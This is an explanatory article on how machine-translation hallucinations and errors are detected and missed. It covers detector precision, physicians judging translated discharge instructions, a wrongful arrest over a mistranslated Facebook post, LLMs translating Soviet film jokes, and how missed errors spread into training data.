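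confidence = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of one translation probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The translation's confidence, measured as the mean natural log of these probabilities, is −0.14. A second translation with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 has a confidence of −0.94, so an editor should look at that one first.

When Guerreiro and colleagues searched 1.3 million translations for natural hallucinations, this score was the best detector that needed no reference translation. They also tried a rule that flags a translation if its most repeated four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source. All 32 translations it flagged were hallucinations, but it missed the other 54 repetitive hallucinations. COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model, missed almost all the translations completely unrelated to their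 source. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that such models are trained on too few terrible translations to recognise one.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested more detectors on the same 3,415 suspicious translations. One was LaBSE, a network that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It flags a translation if its list is very different from the source's. Another detector measured how much the source contributed to the translation. The table gives each detector's precision when its threshold is loose enough to catch 90 percent of the hallucinations.

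| Detector | All hallucinations | Completely unrelated output |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Contribution of the source | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE similarity | 25.9% | 70.3% |

An editor who used LaBSE to choose which translations to check would read about three others for every hallucination, and one who used the model's confidence would read about six. Some of those others contain lesser errors, so the time is not all wasted. But hallucinations made up almost a tenth of this collection because the researchers had selected suspicious translations. They are much rarer in ordinary output, so an editor would have to read many more translations to find each one.

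In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built a detector for errors in English translations from Sinhala, one of the main languages of Sri Lanka. They started with Sinhala sentences paired with good English translations. They damaged English sentences by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or having a model loosely rewrite them. Then they trained a network to read the source and the translation together and mark the wrong words.

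On a test set in which half the translations were damaged, the detector caught 97.7 percent of the damaged ones, with a precision of 94.9 percent. It also flagged every correct English sentence that the researchers paired with the wrong Sinhala source, which shows that it used the source. It had the most trouble with errors like the headmaster giving the detention, where the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager".

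The detector also flagged 4.5 percent of the good translations. That hardly matters when half the translations are bad, but it matters a great deal when almost none are. If p is the share of translations that are hallucinations, the number of good translations an editor reads for each hallucination found is

(1 − p) × 0.045 / (p × 0.977)

| Share of hallucinations | Precision | Good translations read per hallucination, with the detector | Without it |
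|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 71% | 0.4 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 5 | 99 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.7% | 138 | 2,999 |

The last row uses the rate of confirmed hallucinations in the study from Alibaba and Tianjin University. At ten seconds per sentence, an editor would find one hallucination about every 23 minutes with the detector, compared with more than eight hours without it. The detector therefore saves over 95 percent of the reading, even though more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. But it would be hard to keep the editor attentive through 138 false alarms, since the editors in QE4PE lost patience with highlights that were right far more often.

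The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well on real output as on damaged sentences, which is optimistic. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that it tends to flag harmless paraphrases and words that English needs but Sinhala leaves out, such as subject pronouns. When they ran it on eight translation systems, it flagged between 3.4 percent of the output (a small NLLB model) and 29 percent (OPUS-MT, an open model covering many languages). The NLLB figure is below the detector's own false-alarm rate, so all of those alarms could be false. Nobody checked the flagged sentences by hand.

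### Readers who cannot check the source

Many people who use machine translation don't know the other language. In the United States, for example, doctors sometimes use Google Translate to write instructions for patients leaving the emergency department. An earlier study found that 2 percent of the sentences Google Translate translated into Spanish and 8 percent of those it translated into Chinese contained errors that could cause clinically significant harm.

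Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether doctors can judge such translations with some help. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. About three in ten used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month. The physicians read 28 sentences from real instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, then decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence.

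Three bilingual physicians had already judged the translations. They found 13 of the 28 inadequate, and nine of them posed a moderate or greater risk to the patient. The share is high because the researchers chose difficult sentences. In one translation, which the bilingual physicians considered life-threatening, the instructions for a seizure patient included a week of "Clonazepam-am-bridge".

Each physician judged the translations first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality-estimation verdict, which rated the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw Google's back-translation of the Chinese into English.

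Quality-estimation verdicts and back-translations both improved the physicians' decisions. Physicians who saw the verdicts made better decisions overall, on a score that gave more weight to correct answers when the physician was confident. Those who saw back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors. Everyone saw the same sentences twice, so some of the improvement over the first round may come from the second look, but that does not affect the comparison between the two groups.

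The verdicts themselves explain part of the difference. This is how quality estimation classed the nine risky translations:

| Risk to the patient | Consistent | Most of the meaning | Only some of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Life-threatening | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both high-risk translations supposedly kept most of the meaning. That may be true, since a sentence with one wrong drug name can be right in every other word. An overall quality score does not distinguish a wrong dose from a clumsy phrase, but a back-translation at least lets a doctor check whether the text makes medical sense.

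Back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation can introduce a new error or repair one from the first. If a system translates "kick the bucket" word for word into Chinese and then word for word back, the English will look perfect even though the Chinese is wrong. Mehandru and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people used back-translation while booking a hotel in a language they did not speak. Back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations.

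### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic with a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a Haaretz report that says no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* says the police questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake.

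The police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man they suspected of incitement and then released him, according to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The other details come from Haaretz.

Arabic speakers told the newspaper that the word, as Facebook transliterated it, does not exist in Arabic but looks a little like the verb "to hurt". They thought any Arabic speaker would see the difference, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*. The cause of the error inside Facebook's system is not public, so the case is not evidence that rare wording caused it.

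The case is better evidence of how context can make a wrong translation believable. Attackers had used similar bulldozers as weapons, so "attack them" seemed to fit the photo. If the photo had shown a birthday cake, the officers might have questioned the translation. Readers are least likely to doubt a fluent error when it matches what they expect or fear, and here the only reliable check was to ask someone who knew Arabic.

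### Errors that take cultural knowledge to see

Sometimes even comparing the source and the translation word by word is not enough to catch an error. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) studied 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. They took the lines from an older online poll of the films' fans.

One line comes from a banquet at the tsar's palace, where the table is covered with black and red caviar. A character announces a rare treat from overseas, "eggplant caviar", which is the Russian name for a cheap canned vegetable spread that every Soviet viewer knew. In English, "eggplant caviar" sounds like another expensive kind of caviar, so the joke is lost. When the prompt didn't warn them about this, GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used "caviar" in every translation. When the prompt included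 a human-approved explanation of the joke, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the word every time, while GPT-5.2 still used it in 11 of 14 attempts.

In another line, a character lists stolen goods: Shpak's tape recorder and the ambassador's medallion. GPT-5.2 translated it as "Shpak has a tape recorder, the envoy has a medallion", which is wrong because they no longer have these things. The Russian grammar allows this reading, however, and an editor who saw the line without the rest of the film would probably accept it.

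Software that predicts translation difficulty did not help find the lines that needed attention. The researchers ranked all 5,110 subtitle entries in the five films by predicted difficulty and checked how often an entry from a famous line ranked above an ordinary one. With Sentinel-src, the best predictor for ordinary text, the entry from the famous line ranked higher about 50 percent of the time on average, which is no better than chance. Most of the famous lines are short and use plain words. Opus 5.5 did better when it could search the web for well-known quotations. It found 58 of the 71, but explained only 47 of them correctly.

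Automatic scores didn't help either. One of the researchers ranked translations made with different kinds of prompt, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. For GPT-6 Sol, three quality-estimation metrics and an LLM judge that read the whole film tended slightly towards the opposite order, with average correlations between −0.18 and −0.31. Scoring only the famous lines made the metrics worse, probably because they give higher scores to literal wording, as they do with idioms. LLMs that were also given the approved explanation and a model translation reached correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. As in the Last Translation Benchmark, a judge did much better when a person had already identified the problem.

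The human evaluator counted the equivalent of about one major error in every four of these lines when GPT-6 Sol translated them without the explanations, and about one in every 18 when it had them. The evaluator had approved the explanations, and so may have favoured translations that followed them. But on one film, the evaluator gave GPT-5.2 its worst score for the translations made with the explanations.

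The study did not test post-editors, but it suggests that an editor who knows the source culture could mark the difficult lines before the system translates anything, instead of looking for errors afterwards. Writing and checking the explanations and model translations took each annotator less than a working day per film.

### Time, trust and reused corrections

Faster editors do not necessarily miss more errors. In QE4PE, the fastest editors improved the drafts about as much as the slowest. But they were fast by habit and could set their own pace, so the result is weak evidence about editors working to a tight deadline. When the researchers asked about post-editing in general, one Dutch translator said that it is often poorly paid and leaves translators less in touch with the text. Another thought that using it to save money lowers quality. Editors who are paid by the word have an incentive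 to accept a sentence that reads well.

Companies can also drop the editor altogether. Zimmerman told the BBC that machine output is now good enough to make this tempting across the industry. He considers unedited AI translation suitable for many internal documents and product lists, but not for an encyclopedia.

An error that an editor misses can spread if somebody reuses the text. The translation memory will offer it again as an approved translation, and a developer may use the stored pairs to train the next system. Some quality-estimation models also learn from how much editors changed each draft, so they treat an unchanged sentence as a good one. In QE4PE, none of the editors without highlights corrected the three wrong acronyms in one document. A model trained on their work would learn to treat all three as correct. Missed errors in translations on public sites such as Wikipedia can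 also end up in the training text of later LLMs.

Post-editors' corrections are still valuable training data because they show what a system got wrong on real text, but they over-represent the errors that people notice. A system trained on these corrections may stop producing clumsy phrasing long before it stops reversing who did what to whom, such as who gave whom detention. Its remaining errors would then be harder for the next editor to see.

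A company can estimate how many errors its editors miss by planting some, as Sarti and colleagues did. Suppose its editors correct 44 percent of the planted errors and 40 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the draft contained around 40 / 0.44, or 91, real errors, and about 51 remain. If the company plants obvious mistakes, such as garbled words, its editors will catch nearly all of them and it will badly underestimate how many real errors remain.
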